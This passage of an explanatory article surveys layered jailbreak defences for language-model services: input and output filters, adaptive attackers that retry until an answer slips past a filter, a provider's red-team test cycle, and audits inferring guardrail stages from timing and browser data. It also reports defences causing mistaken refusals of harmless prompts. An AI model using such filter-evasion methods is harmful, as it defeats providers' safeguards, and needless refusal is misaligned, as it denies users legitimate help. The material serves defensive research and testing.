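| Two input guards chosen to save memory | 86.7% | -9.6% | -0.02 s |

On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same combinations of defences reduced attack success by 85% to 100%. They also rejected 1.2% to 8.0% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Neither model rejected any of these prompts without the added defences.

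The layers overlapped in what they missed. In the four-guard combination, the input pair alone reduced attack success by 82.3% and the output pair alone by 83.7%. If the two pairs had failed independently, about 2.9% of the original attack success would have remained. The actual figure was 5.4%, nearly twice as much. (The calculation is rough because these are averages over different attacks.)

Three input guards with no output guard reduced attack success by 94.2%, almost as much as the four-guard combination, though answer quality fell slightly more. A provider may therefore gain as much from adding a different kind of guard as from adding a guard at a new stage of the pipeline.

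Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, and each attack had to succeed with a single prompt. An attacker who knows about the guards, or keeps adjusting to them, could do better than these attacks did.

### Attackers who keep trying

Xin and colleagues ran a small test of an attacker who takes the filter into account. The standard version of TAP stopped once the model itself gave a harmful answer, and 28.4% of its attacks got past OpenAI's filter. The adapted version continued until an answer also passed the filter, and succeeded 88.3% of the time. Without a filter, the success rate was 97.6%. The filter raised the average number of rounds from 2.03 to 3.42 but prevented few of the eventual successes.

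This result doesn't show how much the attacker gained from knowing about the filter, because the adapted version also made more attempts. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) come closer to separating the two effects in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. For their defence, they instructed the model to treat the user's text as data, reminded it of its safety rules, and had it reread each answer before release. They tested 300 harmful requests, first with one fixed prompt each and then with an attacker who had up to ten attempts.

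| Model and defence | Success with a fixed prompt | Success within ten attempts | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, undefended | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layered defence | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The harmless prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer mistaken refusals. Even so, the rate of mistaken refusals was substantial, and on Qwen the attacker still succeeded on nearly half the requests.

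The check on answers provided much of the protection. With fixed prompts, attacks on Qwen succeeded 18.3% of the time against the extra instructions alone and 9.7% of the time once the check was added. The check caused only 16 of the 49 mistaken refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. In Xin and colleagues' results, checking prompts was more valuable. The difference makes sense because Bayoumi and colleagues' input layer only added instructions, which the model could fail to follow, whereas Xin and colleagues used separate filters.

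To test how much the replies helped the attacker, Bayoumi and colleagues ran a further 100 requests on Qwen with the replies hidden from it. The attacker was told only when an attempt had failed, but it still succeeded on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies. Most of its advantage over a fixed prompt therefore came from trying again. The difference of seven was not statistically significant, though the published p-value suggests that reading the replies could raise the success rate by as much as about 18 percentage points.

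Neither attacker knew which defence was in place, so the experiment did not measure the value of that knowledge. It does suggest that making refusals less informative adds little protection if the provider also allows unlimited attempts.

### A provider's test cycle

A provider can use its logs to check what outsiders can infer and whether each layer works. Bayoumi and colleagues found a serious flaw by breaking down results this way. In their first design, a classifier decided which prompts needed protection, but it cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. They removed the classifier and applied the defence to every request.

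In an invented example, a tutoring chatbot has an input filter, a safety-trained model and an output filter that reads finished answers. The provider sends it 300 forbidden requests and 500 harmless ones through ordinary customer accounts. For each request, the logs record which filters ran and which component, if any, stopped it. Testers who can't see the logs use only the replies, technical data and response times to guess which component produced each refusal.

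In the first round, the testers correctly identify which defence caused 228 of the 270 refusals, or 84%. Always guessing "input filter" would have been right 56% of the time. They also notice that late refusals, the expected sign of the output filter, never follow requests for long answers.

The logs show that this happened because the output filter has a length limit and the service has been delivering longer answers unchecked. The model wrote 60 forbidden answers, and the filter blocked 30 of the 36 short ones but none of the 24 long ones. The provider changes the service to split long answers into parts short enough for the filter to check. It also removes a response header that appeared only when the input filter blocked a request.

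In the second round, the output filter blocks 50 of the 60 forbidden answers. The testers now correctly identify the source of 64% of the refusals, compared with 52% if they always guessed "input filter". Some late refusals still point to the output filter, but the provider decides that hiding them isn't worth making users wait longer.

A month later, the provider switches to a new model and repeats the test.

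| Result | First round | After the fix | New model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked by the input filter | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Refused by the model | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Blocked by the output filter | 30 | 50 | 92 |
| Forbidden answers delivered | 30 | 10 | 18 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 500 | 10 | 16 | 16 |

The service still stops 94% of the forbidden requests, compared with 97% before the update. With only 300 requests, the rise from 10 to 18 delivered answers could easily be chance, but the fall in model refusals from 90 to 40 is too large for that. Because the new model refuses much less often, the output filter now has to catch 110 forbidden answers instead of 60. A provider that counted only total refusals might not notice this change until the output filter failed.

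A real test would also need new prompts and repeated attempts, since a fixed set of prompts can make a defence look better than it is. This need not take much compute, as Bayoumi and colleagues' attacks took about four minutes per request on a single consumer GPU. Luo and Han point out that some providers apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, so an account that sends hundreds of forbidden requests may face stricter filters than an ordinary account.

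### What outside audits have found

Outsiders can sometimes locate filters without measuring response times. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (NDSS 2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They asked 80 politically sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, repeated each five times in March 2025, and recorded the data sent to their browser.

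All five services blocked some prompts before answering and withdrew some answers during or after generation. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some requests after searching the web but before answering. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, while Doubao blocked only 14.

The browser data often identified the stage directly. Qwen's error messages, for example, showed whether the block concerned the input or the output. On DeepSeek, a user who saw only the page couldn't tell an input block from an output block or a model refusal. When DeepSeek or Qwen withdrew an answer, the browser had usually already received most of it.

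When the same questions were repeated in five runs, input blocks on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao were the same every time, but only 29 of 349 output-block cases recurred in all five. This is expected because an input filter reads the same question each time, while an output filter reads a new answer. An auditor who asks only once can therefore miss an output filter. If a filter blocks the answers to a question 40% of the time, a single test has a 60% chance of missing it, but five tests have only an 8% chance.

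Auditors also need to test the version that people use. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the website and the API. Two human annotators and two language models judged which version of each reply was more heavily moderated.

| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
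| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that the websites were consistently stricter than the APIs. All the comparisons point that way, but only Claude's differences are too large to attribute easily to chance. Claude agreed with the human annotators on only 14% of the ChatGPT moderation judgments. A separate classifier found much more moderation on ChatGPT's website than through its API, but slightly less on Gemini's website than through its API.

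Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see what caused the differences between the website and the API. One may have a stricter guardrail, and the two may also give the model different instructions. Reply lengths differed too. ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long on the website, while Gemini's were 34% longer through the API. An auditor using response times would therefore need a separate baseline for each interface.

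The audit by Lipphardt and colleagues would have been more informative if it had distinguished guardrail blocks from model refusals. However, protections against automated use can obstruct auditors as well as attackers. The services blocked the researchers' software, so they had to enter the website prompts by hand.

### The dispute over secrecy

Keeping a defence secret forces attackers to experiment on the live service, where they use up queries and the provider can limit their accounts or notice what they are doing. If the guardrail is public, they can practise privately as often as they like. The adapted version of TAP, for example, could check every answer against the filter it had to pass. A secret design also gives the provider time to find and fix flaws before attackers learn where to look.

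Villa and colleagues argue that such secrecy prevents security researchers from giving useful feedback. They want AI companies to adopt shared guardrails that the wider safety community can test and improve. A start-up could then use a well-tested guardrail instead of building its own. *SoK*, the survey of guardrails, supports part of their case. It finds that developers tend to work in isolation and that current evaluations often don't reflect the constraints of real services.

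Providers may not be able to keep their defences secret for long. Researchers have inferred parts of several designs from response times, refusal wording and browser data, and a determined attacker could do the same. The public and honest customers are less likely to make that effort, so they may know less about the defences than attackers do.

The strongest objection to shared guardrails is that one flaw could affect many services at once. Suppose ten services each have their own guardrail, with a 5% chance of a serious flaw each year. On average, 0.5 services are affected per year, and there is a 40% chance that at least one is. If all ten use one guardrail that open testing has made safer, with a 1% chance of a serious flaw each year, the average falls to 0.1, but any flaw affects all ten. Attackers would also have more reason to search for flaws in a shared guardrail, although a single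 correction could protect every service that installed it promptly.

Evidence on how easily attacks transfer is mixed. *STACK* (2025) reports a 33% success rate for attacks prepared without any contact with the target system. In Bayoumi and colleagues' study, only 7% of the attacks that had beaten the defended Qwen model also worked when tried once on Llama behind the same defence. An attack must get past the model as well as the guardrail, so one that works on one service may fail on another with the same guardrail. Villa and colleagues suggest that a provider use the same guardrails on all its models. This would remove differences that attackers can exploit, but it would also spread any flaw across the provider's products.

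Providers could disclose what their filters check and how often they make mistakes, while keeping current thresholds and word lists private. Researchers already make similar compromises with dangerous material. Bayoumi and colleagues share their successful attacks only on request, and Villa and colleagues encrypted the harmful prompts in their public dataset.

Luo and Han suggest that providers' own red-teaming programmes could let outside researchers change a system's safety settings. Researchers could then run the same prompts with a filter on and off, which Deng and colleagues could not do when they tested Bard and Bing Chat.
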